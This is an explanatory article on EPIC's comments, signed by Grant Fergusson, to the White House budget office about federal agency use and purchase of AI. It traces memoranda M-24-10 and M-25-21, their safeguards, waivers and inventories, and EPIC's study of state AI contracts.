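# Grant Fergusson and EPIC on How US Federal Agencies Use and Buy AI

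## Who Grant Fergusson is, and the rules and research behind EPIC's comments

Grant Fergusson is an American lawyer who worked on government use of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest research center that opened in Washington in 1994. He wrote EPIC's 2023 study of how US states buy AI, and he signed two sets of comments that EPIC sent to the White House budget office while it was writing AI rules for federal agencies. The first, sent in December 2023, responded to draft rules on how agencies use AI. The second, sent with five other organizations in April 2024, answered questions about how agencies buy AI. Together, the comments ask for safeguards on AI uses that can seriously harm people, records and oversight that would expose agencies that skip those safeguards, and contracts that hold AI vendors to the same rules.

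Few dated sources describe Fergusson. When Fergusson (2023) summarized his study, *Outsourced & Automated*, for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that October, he was listed as an Equal Justice Works Fellow at EPIC who focused on state and local government. Equal Justice Works is a nonprofit that funds lawyers to do public interest work. He was still an EPIC contact in late April 2024. EPIC's undated staff list does not include him, so he has probably left since.

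### The budget office and its memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that carries out the president's policies for running the federal government. Besides its budget work, it sets policy on purchasing and information technology, often through memoranda to the heads of agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the origins of the memoranda on AI. Sorelle Friedler contributed to the first of them while at the White House science office, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

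An OMB memorandum is an instruction inside the executive branch that agencies must follow, not a statute or a regulation on private business. M-24-10, which OMB issued in 2024 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also rests on acts of Congress. Because OMB took its definition of "agency" from those statutes, the memorandum covers independent regulatory agencies that the presidents' own AI orders left out. It gave each agency 180 days to publish either a compliance plan or a written statement that it does not use and does not expect to use covered AI, and it requires agencies to update that document every two years until 2036.

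OMB wrote that M-24-10 "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty system cannot sue under the memorandum, though other law may help. If an agency ignores the memorandum, its own officials and OMB are mainly responsible for enforcing it.

OMB's authority came from two laws and two executive orders. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress told OMB to write guidance for agencies, with public input, that would guard against bias and unintended consequences. Late that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set nine principles for government AI and required agencies to list their uses of it. By 2022 OMB had still not issued the guidance, so Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act and told OMB to draw on the principles in Trump's order. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October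 2023 added a requirement for minimum safeguards wherever government AI affects "people's rights or safety". Biden told OMB to take them partly from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022, and partly from a risk management framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The two statutes and the 2020 order survived, so OMB could rewrite its guidance but still had a duty to issue some. The sequence, mostly from Friedler and Selbst:

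- 1 November 2023: OMB releases a 26-page draft memorandum on agency use of AI, two days after Biden signs Executive Order 14110. (Nobody writes 26 pages of federal policy in two days; the draft was well under way before the order.)
- 5 December 2023: EPIC comments on the draft.
- 28 March 2024: OMB issues the final version, M-24-10, and the next day publishes a request for information on buying AI.
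- 29 April 2024: EPIC and its five partners answer that request.
- 24 September 2024: OMB issues M-24-18, on buying AI.
- 23 January 2025: Trump gives OMB sixty days to revise both memoranda.
- 3 April 2025: OMB, ten days late, replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21 and M-24-18 with M-25-22.

The April 2025 memoranda seem to have changed the rules on buying AI more than the rules on using it. On use, Friedler and Selbst find more continuity than they expected. OMB cut the text from about 14,700 words to 9,700 and dropped its explicit discussion of equity, but it kept the definition of AI, the officials in charge, the public lists and the rule that an agency must stop using AI that fails the minimum safeguards. Friedler has some stake in the survival of the earlier memorandum, since she worked on it. On purchasing, M-24-18 had aimed for cooperation between agencies, lower risk and a competitive market,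 according to a summary by the consultancy ML Strategies (2024). In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2025) wrote that the new administration "all but erases" that memorandum.

### The terms

EPIC's comments use OMB's terms. Under M-24-10, AI is *rights-impacting* when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects a person's or entity's rights, opportunities or access to services. It is *safety-impacting* when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. M-25-21 merged the two into a single category, *high-impact AI*. An agency must apply a set of safeguards, the *minimum practices*, to AI in any of these categories or stop using it. One of these practices is the *AI impact assessment*, a written account of a system's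 purpose, expected benefit, risks and data that the agency completes before using the system.

Each agency has a *Chief AI Officer*, who oversees its AI and can grant a *waiver*, a written decision to excuse a particular use from one or more minimum practices. Each agency also publishes an *AI use case inventory*, a yearly list of the ways it uses AI. A *vendor* is a company that sells AI systems or services to an agency, and the *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (FAR) is the main body of rules for federal purchasing. Since the E-Government Act of 2002, an agency has also had to carry out a *privacy impact assessment* before it buys or builds technology that handles identifiable personal data.

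OMB took its definition of AI from a 2018 defense statute. The definition covers systems that learn from data, act in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or do tasks that call for human-like perception or planning. OMB added that no system is too technically simple to count. The definition therefore includes, for example, the logistic regressions (a basic statistical method) that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to score patients' health risks. M-24-10 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system.

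### Two comments with many authors

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), dated 5 December, respond to OMB's November draft of M-24-10, and OMB may have changed the passages they criticize before issuing the final memorandum. EPIC supported the draft's main measures, asked OMB to tighten them, and urged it to encourage AI only where a tool meets a need the agency has already defined. It also warned OMB against proceeding without a way to ensure that agencies comply, and asked that any national security exemptions be narrow. Fergusson signed the comments with Wiener, John Davisson and Ben Winters. Davisson, then EPIC's director of litigation, and Winters, then its senior counsel, were both senior to Fergusson.

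Six organizations jointly produced the second set, *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget’s Request for Information* (2024): EPIC; the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University; the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Fight for the Future, both digital rights groups; TechTonic Justice, which works on AI's effects on low-income people; and UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization. Fergusson and the Brennan Center's Amos Toh are the contacts for questions. The groups identified two gaps in federal purchasing, too little information from vendors and no good way to adjust a purchase when new risks appear, and used tools for monitoring social media as their running example.

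No sentence in either document can be credited to Fergusson alone. The April comments cite the state study and name him as its author. That citation shows where some of the arguments came from, but not who drafted the comments.

The comments' influence is also easy to overstate. On the day OMB issued M-24-10, EPIC wrote in *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) that the memo advanced practices "championed by EPIC", and listed AI impact assessments first. EPIC had championed them, but OMB's draft already included them, and EPIC had praised OMB for that. Friedler and Selbst trace much of M-24-10's content to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and trace the Blueprint to a decade of work by civil rights groups, academics and government staff.

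### *Outsourced & Automated*

EPIC (2023) published the state study on 14 September 2023, with Fergusson as its sole author and nine colleagues as contributors. The study grew out of a smaller project that EPIC's lawyers began in 2021 to learn which District of Columbia agencies used AI. They found far more AI use than they expected and widened the search to the states.

*Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023) describes its research method in an appendix. EPIC first used news stories, court filings and public contracting databases to list state and local agencies that reportedly used AI, focusing mainly on criminal justice, employment, health, housing and welfare. It then sent those agencies open records requests for contracts and supporting documents, such as validation studies, data sharing agreements and privacy impact assessments. Most requests named a particular system or vendor.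 The appendix lists 47 agencies across 27 states and the District of Columbia, 21 of which provided no responsive documents. To fill the gaps, EPIC searched contracting databases in all fifty states, interviewed agency employees and corresponded with legal aid organizations.

The result was 621 contracts. Fergusson sorts the systems that affect decisions about people into four common functions. Risk scoring rates how likely someone is to do something, such as reoffend or drop out of school. Eligibility screening checks whether applicants for public benefits meet the rules. Fraud detection looks for mismatches between an application and other databases, and predictive policing covers crime mapping and automated surveillance. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, leads the list of the top ten vendors with a system for unemployment claims. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis are data brokers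 as well as software sellers, and Northpointe (now Equivant) sold COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Only one of the ten, Aisera, sold generative AI, in the form of chatbots and assistants for agency staff.

Fergusson says agencies buy these systems because purchasing rules reward price and speed over oversight, vendors market them aggressively, and government has a shortage of AI expertise. Many of the contracts came through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a master agreement and other states buy under it without seeking their own bids.

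The worst case in the study is Michigan's. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency paid Fast Enterprises $47 million to build and run MiDAS, a claims system with built-in fraud detection. MiDAS flagged applicants for fraud if they left a field blank, and it miscalculated their income, which produced more flags. People who disputed a finding got a questionnaire with answers already filled in, and those answers caused them to be flagged again. MiDAS falsely accused more than 40,000 residents. The case is strong evidence that such a system can do great damage before anyone stops it, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because EPIC chose its targets partly from news coverage and lawsuits, where failures are more likely to appear.

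On its web page for the study, EPIC (2023) gives the contracts a "total possible market reach of over $720 million". Several cooperative agreements had no fixed price, so EPIC estimated a maximum for each contract by assuming that every participating state bought everything the vendor offered. The figure is therefore a rough ceiling for these 621 contracts. It is not an estimate of what states spend on AI, since EPIC never claimed to have found all the contracts.

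The figures are also hard to reconcile. The top ten vendors account for more than $715 million (the study misprints the sum, but Deloitte's $193 million alone rules out a smaller reading). That would leave roughly $5 million for all the other vendors in the sample combined, which more likely reflects missing prices than a market with ten sellers. Some contracts, like one for tenant screening in the District, set a fee per search and no total. In his summary, Fergusson reports that Deloitte received an estimated $193 million across 16 state contracts, but in the study he writes that it made over $410 million from at least eight states during the pandemic. The two figures cannot both cover all of Deloitte's state business in AI. The ranking of vendors is also uncertain, because Aisera comes fourth with services "available to 40 states", which does not mean that 40 states bought them.

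The study's definition of AI is also broader than OMB's. Fergusson counts any system that automates a process or that aids or replaces human decision-making, including fixed rules that work like a flowchart. This makes sense for studying who is refused benefits and why, since a bad rule can hurt people as much as a bad model. But such rules do not fit easily into OMB's definition, so some of the 621 systems might not count as AI under M-24-10 if a federal agency ran them.

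The largest limit for federal policy is that the contracts are state contracts. Federal agencies buy under the FAR, while states have their own purchasing rules. The contracts cannot show what share of federal agencies use decision-making software, how often federal systems fail, or how many federal AI contracts skip competition. They do show that a small set of companies sells such software to many governments, and that outsiders struggle to get the paperwork. Some agencies sent nothing, and Illinois withheld documents on a fraud detection system as "proprietary and confidential".

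The comments to OMB sometimes extend the study's findings about state agencies to federal ones rather quickly. Fergusson writes in the study that "many agencies" keep no record of what problem an AI system is meant to solve or how to measure its success. In the April 2024 comments, EPIC and the Brennan Center tell OMB that "most agencies" lack sufficient records to monitor vendors' systems, citing those pages of the study and two law review articles. The claim may well be true of federal agencies, but the study is not enough to establish it, because it relies on state contracts and nearly half the agencies on its request list sent no documents.

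## Which AI uses get safeguards, and what the safeguards require

Nearly all of M-24-10's safeguards depended on how an agency classified its AI uses. The agency had to review each current or planned use and decide whether it was rights-impacting, safety-impacting or neither. Agencies had to follow fifteen minimum practices for rights-impacting uses, nine for safety-impacting uses and none for the rest. In its December 2023 comments on the draft, EPIC worried about how agencies would treat borderline uses, such as software that writes notices to people who apply for public benefits.

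A notice generator tells applicants which documents are missing, what to expect, whether they qualify and how to appeal, but it doesn't decide who qualifies. A late, incorrect or missing notice can still keep someone from sending in proof or appealing in time. OMB's draft presumed that AI decisions about benefits eligibility were rights-impacting, but EPIC noted that the draft didn't mention the software that tells people about those decisions. On EPIC's reading, an agency could have applied no safeguards to its notice generator.

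### How agencies sorted their AI uses

OMB's final memorandum classified AI as rights-impacting if its output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect. The decision or action had to concern a particular person or entity, and access to services included the ability to apply for them. Both details matter for the notice generator. The test for safety-impacting AI was slightly looser because it also covered AI that acts directly and required only the potential for a significant impact.

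OMB did not define "principal basis". If a caseworker looked at a risk score before refusing an application, the agency itself judged whether the score had determined the outcome or was one of many factors.

To make it clearer which uses were covered, OMB added Appendix I, which lists fourteen uses presumed to affect safety and fourteen presumed to affect rights. The safety entries include running electrical grids and diagnosing patients. The rights entries include predicting reoffending, screening job applicants, detecting benefits fraud and deciding who is eligible for critical services. A use fell under the appendix if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, which is a looser test than the definition's requirement that the AI be a principal basis for it. The agency's Chief AI Officer could rebut the presumption by finding that the use did not meet the stricter definition.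 The officer needed a written risk assessment of that system in its context, could not delegate the decision, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to the 208 comments on the draft, reports that some commenters found the definitions so broad that they would cover innocuous uses, while others wanted whole fields, such as all AI in health care, on the presumed list. OMB added some uses, removed others and adjusted the definitions. It refused to replace the test with an exhaustive list, because a tool's risk depends on where an agency uses it. OMB gives the example of a program that summarizes text, which needs very different testing for news articles than for veterans' benefits applications.

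### What the practices required

Before an agency used AI in either category, OMB required it to write an AI impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, and have an office that had not worked directly on the system review the results. Afterwards, the agency had to monitor the AI, repeat a human review at least once a year, deal with new risks, and train the staff who operated it. It also had to identify decisions that the AI was not allowed to make without extra human oversight, and describe the system in plain language in its public inventory.

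In the impact assessment, an agency had to state the AI's purpose and expected benefit. It had to measure the benefit if possible, for example as lower costs or shorter waits, and otherwise argue for it, including why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency also had to identify who the AI could affect and how the system could fail, both on its own and when people used it. Finally, it had to document where the data came from, its quality, how well it represented the people concerned, and whether it suited the task. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI.

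Rights-impacting AI came with six more practices. Agencies had to:

- check whether the AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination, harmful bias or less equity
- consult affected communities
- keep monitoring for discrimination
- notify people when AI led to a decision against them
- give those people human review and a possible remedy, where practicable
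- let people opt out in favor of a human, where practicable, though not from AI used only to investigate fraud, cybersecurity incidents or crime

If the agency classified its notice generator as rights-impacting, M-24-10 required it to test whether the notices were correct, monitor the system for declining performance, and give applicants a person to turn to. Otherwise, the memo required none of these safeguards.

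Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put the practices in place or stop using the AI until they complied, unless they had an extension or a waiver. OMB moved the deadline from 1 August, the date in its draft, after many commenters called that too soon.

### EPIC's case for a floor under every use

EPIC praised the practices but argued that their strength was part of the problem, because uses inside the categories would have heavy duties and uses outside them would have none. Agencies would therefore gain by reading the categories narrowly, and vendors would gain by marketing their products as outside them. EPIC's evidence was an analogy to industry lobbying over risk categories in the European Union's AI Act. It had no example of a federal agency doing this, and could hardly have had one, since the rules were still a draft. The argument is sound as reasoning about incentives, but it is a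 little overstated if it means that uses outside the categories would have no duties at all. Agencies still had to list most uses in their inventories and obey existing law on privacy and due process.

EPIC's first proposed remedy was a small set of practices for every AI use. While classifying a system, the agency would record the system's purpose and limits, the data behind it, and any human training or oversight. An independent process would check the classification. EPIC also suggested adding AI questions to agencies' privacy impact assessments, since the E-Government Act lets OMB decide what those assessments contain.

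Friedler and Selbst report that agencies listed more than two thousand AI uses in 2024, so assessing every use could be a lot of work. Some uses, such as detecting invasive bullfrogs, don't need a civil rights review. But EPIC reasonably argued that an agency must look at each use anyway to classify it, so writing down what it found adds little work. EPIC also pointed to laws or bills in Canada, the United Kingdom and three US states that require an assessment of any AI that contributes to a decision.

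OMB's closest reply was to a different proposal, for tiers of high, limited and low risk like those in the European law. OMB rejected it and called its own single threshold "more streamlined". Canada shows that tiers can work in a government. As Friedler and Selbst describe it, a Canadian agency fills in a questionnaire about its system, and the answers produce a risk score that determines how much review the system needs. Answers about mitigation lower the score. An agency might still be tempted to avoid scrutiny, but it would have to slant its answers instead of its classification.

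Under EPIC's proposal, there would at least be a record of the notice generator, provided it counts as AI. That record may not help the applicant. EPIC's suggested minimum covers purpose, data and training, and none of these would by itself reveal that a notice never went out. Finding that out takes testing and monitoring, which EPIC's proposal still requires only for uses above the threshold. The independent check on classification would probably help the applicant more than the basic paperwork, because a reviewer with no stake in the project might classify the generator as rights-impacting.

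### The proposed bans

EPIC also asked OMB to prohibit four uses, or at least to presume that they break the rules: emotion recognition, biometric categorization (inferring traits such as sexuality from physical features), social scoring, and one-to-many facial recognition, which searches for one face among many. It said these systems are inherently harmful and no safeguard could fix them. Its explanation doesn't cover social scoring.

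The argument that a technology is harmful by nature is strongest for emotion recognition. EPIC cites research disputing that faces reliably show what people feel, and if they don't, better software won't help. For one-to-many facial recognition, EPIC relied partly on error rates, quoting a letter in which four senators put the rate of false matches for people of color at up to 100 times the rate for people of Eastern European descent. Error rates can fall as systems improve, so they don't show that the technology is harmful by nature. EPIC also objected that such a search invades the privacy of millions of people to find one suspect, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate system.

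OMB refused to ban any uses. It answered that agencies already had to avoid AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, and that they should remain free to use beneficial AI. It added biometric identification to the presumed list, and the final appendix covers both its use in law enforcement and one-to-many identification in public spaces. The list does not name biometric categorization or social scoring, but it does include emotion detection. An agency could therefore still use emotion recognition if it judged that the system passed its own tests, and EPIC did not want agencies to have that choice.

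Individual agencies can write their own bans. The Department of Homeland Security's AI directive lists prohibited uses, but Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported in October that a new provision lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. A ban that can be waived is closer to EPIC's fallback, a presumption that the use breaks the rules.

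### Data, fuller assessments and a list of failures

Data minimization means collecting and using no more personal data than a task needs. EPIC proposed to bar agencies from collecting, buying or sharing data for AI beyond what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a lawful purpose "that benefits those to whom the data pertains". For example, a tool that generates notices needs a name, an address and a case status, so an agency that gave it the applicant's whole file would have to justify including the other data. Data about children or legally protected traits such as race and age would have to be strictly necessary. EPIC also wanted any AI that uses sensitive data to count as rights-impacting.

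Read literally, though, the wording would rule out much fraud detection and criminal investigation unless another law required the data use, because these activities rarely benefit the person under suspicion. Requiring strict necessity can also make bias testing difficult, since an agency cannot compare error rates by race without data on race. Some commenters told OMB that agencies should gather more demographic data, while others wanted them to gather less. OMB settled on data that agencies already had.

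In the final text, OMB asked agencies to document that data was relevant and likely to be useful, a much weaker test than necessity. Friedler and Selbst offer two reasons why M-24-10 did not focus on privacy. Some officials believed the Privacy Act of 1974 already protected it adequately, and a different part of OMB handled privacy policy. Friedler and Selbst call the first reason anecdotal, but Friedler, as an insider, was in a position to hear it.

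EPIC also wanted the impact assessment to cover more, including the system's inputs and logic, the results of validation studies, any later use of the outputs for another purpose, the procedures for human review, and environmental effects. Other commenters wanted looser requirements and told OMB that fully documenting training data was infeasible for very large datasets and could expose trade secrets. OMB let agencies that could not obtain the data rely on "sufficient descriptive information" from the vendor. It still required agencies to examine vendors' data to some extent, because flawed training data affects how a system performs. OMB addressed environmental effects in its advice on purchasing.

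EPIC's last proposal in this group was an interagency blacklist of decommissioned systems, along with a minimum acceptable standard for all federal AI and independent reviews to find systems that fall below it. M-24-10 requires agencies to stop using AI whose risks they cannot reduce enough, but it does not create a shared list. OMB's reasoning about context implies that a tool that fails in one agency might work in another, so the list should not be an automatic ban. It would still be useful, because an agency about to buy a notice generator would surely want to know that another had just stopped using it.

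### The notice generator under the final text

M-24-10 does not mention notice generators, so whether it covers them has to be inferred from its wording. The first obstacle is its definition of AI. OMB excluded systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", which describes a program that picks a template according to the status of a case. Such a program would be outside the memorandum regardless of the harm it caused. OMB also declined to add automated decision-making systems to the definition, because they do not always use AI. EPIC's basic practices would not have covered the program either, because EPIC proposed them only for AI uses. Fergusson's state study, which EPIC cites for the example, does count such software as AI.

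A generator built on a language model would meet that first requirement, but whether the safeguards cover it is a close question. The argument for coverage is that sending a notice is an action about a specific person, the notice is the AI's output, and a wrong list of documents can affect someone's ability to apply. An agency could reply that a caseworker decides eligibility from the file and the notice only passes on information. The appendix somewhat supports the applicant, because a faulty notice may "significantly influence" an eligibility decision without being its principal basis. If the generator also translates official notices, and the replies are legally binding, the appendix expressly covers the translation.

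A cautious agency would probably include the generator, but one in a hurry could give a plausible reason for leaving it out. That agency would not need a formal rebuttal if it concluded that the generator was never on the presumed list.

EPIC saw the same weakness. On the day OMB issued M-24-10, it wrote that the memo went further than most US rules on AI, but asked OMB to widen the categories beyond systems that serve as the "principal basis" for a decision and to supervise classification more strictly. The ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) called the presumed uses "appropriately broad" but said exceptions and waivers weakened them. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because the ACLU's statement quotes the part of the definition about significant effects and omits the "principal basis" wording that EPIC disliked.

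OMB could have used the broader test in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which, as Friedler and Selbst point out, applies to systems with "the potential to meaningfully impact" people's rights or access to services. A notice generator would almost certainly meet that test, but the test would also cover many more systems than OMB's.

### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

OMB set seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, the single category in M-25-21. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the category as a way to track uses that need "heightened due diligence". Anex-Reis, an analyst quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, expected agencies to find the single category significantly easier to apply because they have only one determination to make.

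Agencies must still test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train operators and provide human oversight. They must still offer human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. They had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. The main differences are these:

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Test for disparities between demographic groups and mitigate harmful ones | Describe any data on protected classes, and plan mitigation for harms such as unlawful discrimination |
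| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice to individuals | Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | No such practice |
| Opt-out | Offer a human alternative, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Accepting risk | Do not use AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | An official signs to accept the risk |
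| Cost | Lower cost is one possible measure of benefit | Summarize direct costs and expected savings |

The signature is an improvement in one respect, since it links the decision to a specific person. But M-25-21's practices no longer require the benefits to outweigh the risks, so the official can sign even when they don't.

Friedler and Selbst stress how much survived, but they see two real shifts: from individual rights toward general risk management, and away from equity. The word "bias" is gone from the text. They allow that some cuts could be tidying, but they think OMB probably meant to weaken the protections against discrimination. M-24-10 told agencies to mitigate harmful bias whether or not it was illegal, while M-25-21 mostly refers to what the law already forbids. The administration has narrowed that too. In a 2025 executive order, President Trump rejected disparate impact, the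 doctrine that a neutral-looking rule can be discriminatory if it falls harder on a protected group. Friedler and Selbst consider that doctrine much more important for algorithms than the one against deliberate unequal treatment.

Other sources support Friedler and Selbst's finding of continuity. Anex-Reis also found more overlap than expected, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes similar elements in a "more flexible, agency-driven model". But Friedler and Selbst seem too generous in judging that the set of covered AI "remains largely consistent", since they note that OMB removed elections and education from the presumed list. Emotion detection, which EPIC wanted to ban, is also no longer on that list, although it could still meet the general definition.

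OMB also changed how the list works. Under M-24-10, the presumption applied when AI would "significantly influence" a listed outcome. Under M-25-21, it applies only when AI already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, so agencies must answer that question, the hardest one, without the list's help. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself. The presumption is also easier to rebut. An appropriate official documents the finding and notifies the Chief AI Officer, and the text no longer requires a risk assessment. Limited pilots are exempt from the practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable.

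For the notice generator, again by inference, the new wording has mixed effects. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact now includes the "ability to apply for" critical federal benefits, which describes the harm from a bad notice rather well. But the agency can cite the footnote and say that the generator is only one step in the process. Rule-based generators are still not covered. If an agency did class its generator as high-impact, the generator would be tested and monitored, and applicants might be able to appeal, but they would have no right to learn that AI had contributed to a decision against them.

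M-25-21 appears to still be in force, since none of the memoranda that the White House lists from December 2025 to April 2026 is titled as an amendment to it. The closest in subject is M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which covers contracts for large language models and expires after two years. It does not restore the old bias testing. OMB uses "unbiased" to mean models that put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, as Government Executive (2025) reported, rather than models that perform equally well across demographic groups.

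Federal hiring offers the clearest sign that EPIC was right about narrow classification. M-25-21's presumed list includes pre-employment screening and hiring. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy across the government, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the category that needs more risk management, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). The office probably reasoned that a human still makes the choice, so the AI is not a principal basis for it. That may be a fair reading of the footnote, and it need not involve bad faith. But an applicant whom the software ranks near the bottom may have little chance by the time a human chooses.

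## How the public and OMB can see and enforce compliance

An agency that wrongly leaves an AI use outside the safeguards is unlikely to announce the mistake, so others have to notice it, mainly through the AI use case inventory. The inventory began with Executive Order 13960 in 2020, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022 in the Advancing American AI Act. Under M-24-10, agencies had to submit their inventories to OMB each year and post public versions. From 2024, they also had to mark which uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting and explain how they managed the risks. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to publish inventories. For Defense uses, and for uses that agencies could not lawfully disclose, OMB asked for yearly totals instead.

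### What EPIC wanted in the inventories

The early inventories were thin. In its 2023 comments, EPIC noted that the Department of Health and Human Services gave only a name, an office and a 200-word summary for each use, and that the Department of Energy's list was full of blank entries. A reader could learn that a tool existed but not whether anyone had tested it. EPIC asked OMB to require six items, each of which would help outsiders check a different safeguard:

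1. **The agency's classification of the use.** Outsiders could compare it with the system's description and challenge a doubtful call.
2. **Requests for extensions and waivers, with reasons.** These would show which safeguards the agency wanted to delay or skip.
3. **The AI impact assessment, with methods and results.** Readers could judge whether the agency had measured the benefits and risks or merely asserted them.
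4. **Records of how the agency built or bought the system**, including vendors, contracts, training methods and early tests. A researcher who knew that a product had failed in one state could look for it in federal agencies.
5. **Procedures and results of ongoing testing.** Several years of results could reveal a system in decline.
6. **Incident reports** on errors, bias and other harms, with the agency's planned fix.

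EPIC suggested modeling the incident reports on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Each report would describe what happened, analyze the facts, assess the likely root causes and set out a plan to fix the problem. If a notice generator stopped sending letters for a month, for example, another agency with the same product could read the report and check its own system. But the reports would be less independent than the board's, because agencies would be writing about their own failures, while the board doesn't run the airlines it investigates.

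OMB refused to make the inventory requirements stricter. In its reply to the public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), it said stricter requirements could conflict with existing limits on publishing classified information, sensitive law enforcement information, personal data and internal deliberations. Those limits are a good reason to redact parts of a document but not to withhold all of it, especially since EPIC had asked for publication only as far as existing law allowed.

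### Budgets and the privacy precedent

EPIC expected agencies to neglect their duties if they faced no consequences. As its main evidence, it told OMB that many agencies still failed to write or publish privacy impact assessments two decades after Congress required them. It cited its own lawsuits against the Postal Service, the Commerce Department and the FBI.

No court in those cases found that an agency had broken the privacy assessment law. EPIC sued Commerce over the Census Bureau's plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, arguing that the bureau had not completed the necessary assessments. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the case dismissed for lack of standing, because EPIC had not shown that the missing assessments injured its members. In 2022 a district judge dismissed the Postal Service case, over a program that monitored social media, also for lack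 of standing. The 2014 FBI decision was about EPIC's legal fees in a public records suit.

The cases are therefore weak evidence that agencies neglect the duty, but they show how hard it is for outsiders to enforce it. That arguably helps EPIC's argument more than proof of neglect would. Since the public cannot sue under M-24-10 itself, most of the enforcement falls to OMB.

OMB reviews agencies' spending requests before the president sends a combined budget to Congress. EPIC wanted OMB to approve these requests only if the agency had followed the minimum practices and reported on them. Agencies would also have to prove that money meant for managing AI risk was spent on it. EPIC asked OMB to pay particular attention to waivers and to decisions that a use of AI fell outside the safeguards, because OMB has historically scrutinized agencies less when they loosen rules than when they tighten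 them.

A threat to its budget would get an agency's attention, but it could make the problem worse if the agency is failing because it cannot afford people to test its systems. EPIC stressed that testing takes money. Withholding funds only from the noncompliant AI project would make more sense than holding up the agency's whole budget request.

OMB answered that it had other means of oversight and did not consider it "necessary or appropriate to precommit" to these consequences, particularly when the relevant laws and orders did not specify them. It did not say that the law forbade them. When one commenter doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using noncompliant AI, OMB cited AI statutes and its older powers over federal information policy. OMB could probably have imposed budget conditions, but it preferred to keep its discretion.

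### Waivers and extensions

Even an agency that classified a use correctly could avoid the safeguards in M-24-10 in two ways. One was to ask OMB for a non-renewable extension of up to one year. The agency had to explain why it couldn't comply in time, what protections it had in the meantime and how it would eventually comply.

The other way was a waiver from the agency's Chief AI Officer. The officer had to assess the risks of the specific system and find that a safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

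EPIC feared that agencies would grant waivers liberally. Other commenters wanted OMB to set time limits on waivers or abolish them. OMB agreed to have agencies publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, and to have the officer certify every year that the waiver was still valid. This covered much of the second item on EPIC's list. But OMB set no expiry date, so an officer could keep certifying the same waiver.

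The officer's job also contains a conflict, because the person who decides when safeguards may lapse is expected to promote AI. The White House's 2025 fact sheet describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Under the previous administration, M-24-10 also told the officers to advocate for the benefits of AI, and EPIC had asked OMB to rewrite that duty when the memo was still a draft.

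OMB granted many extensions at first, covering 206 uses in the 2024 cycle, after agencies reported problems including trouble with independent evaluations and impact assessments, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses that year, so more than half may have received extensions, although the two figures may come from different versions of the inventory.

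Waivers seem rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, an article on the April 2026 deadline, calls the Department of Energy "one of the only agencies with a waiver in use". The waiver excuses a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. Energy classes the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

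Agencies may have little use for waivers because reclassifying a system is easier. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* explains that once an agency rebuts the presumption in writing, none of the minimum practices apply to that use. A waiver covers only the practices it names.

### National security and the consular database

M-24-10's exemption for national security systems could be broad, because the statutory definition includes any agency information system whose use "involves intelligence activities". EPIC worried that an agency could exempt an entire system because an intelligence agency sometimes used it.

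EPIC's example was the State Department's Consular Consolidated Database, which holds records on visa applicants and US citizens and connects to the department's facial recognition system. EPIC cited a 2016 news report that said the database held more than 290 million passport-related records and 184 million visa records. Consular staff use it mainly for ordinary decisions about visas, passports and services, but intelligence agencies can also access it under agreements that EPIC obtained through a public records lawsuit.

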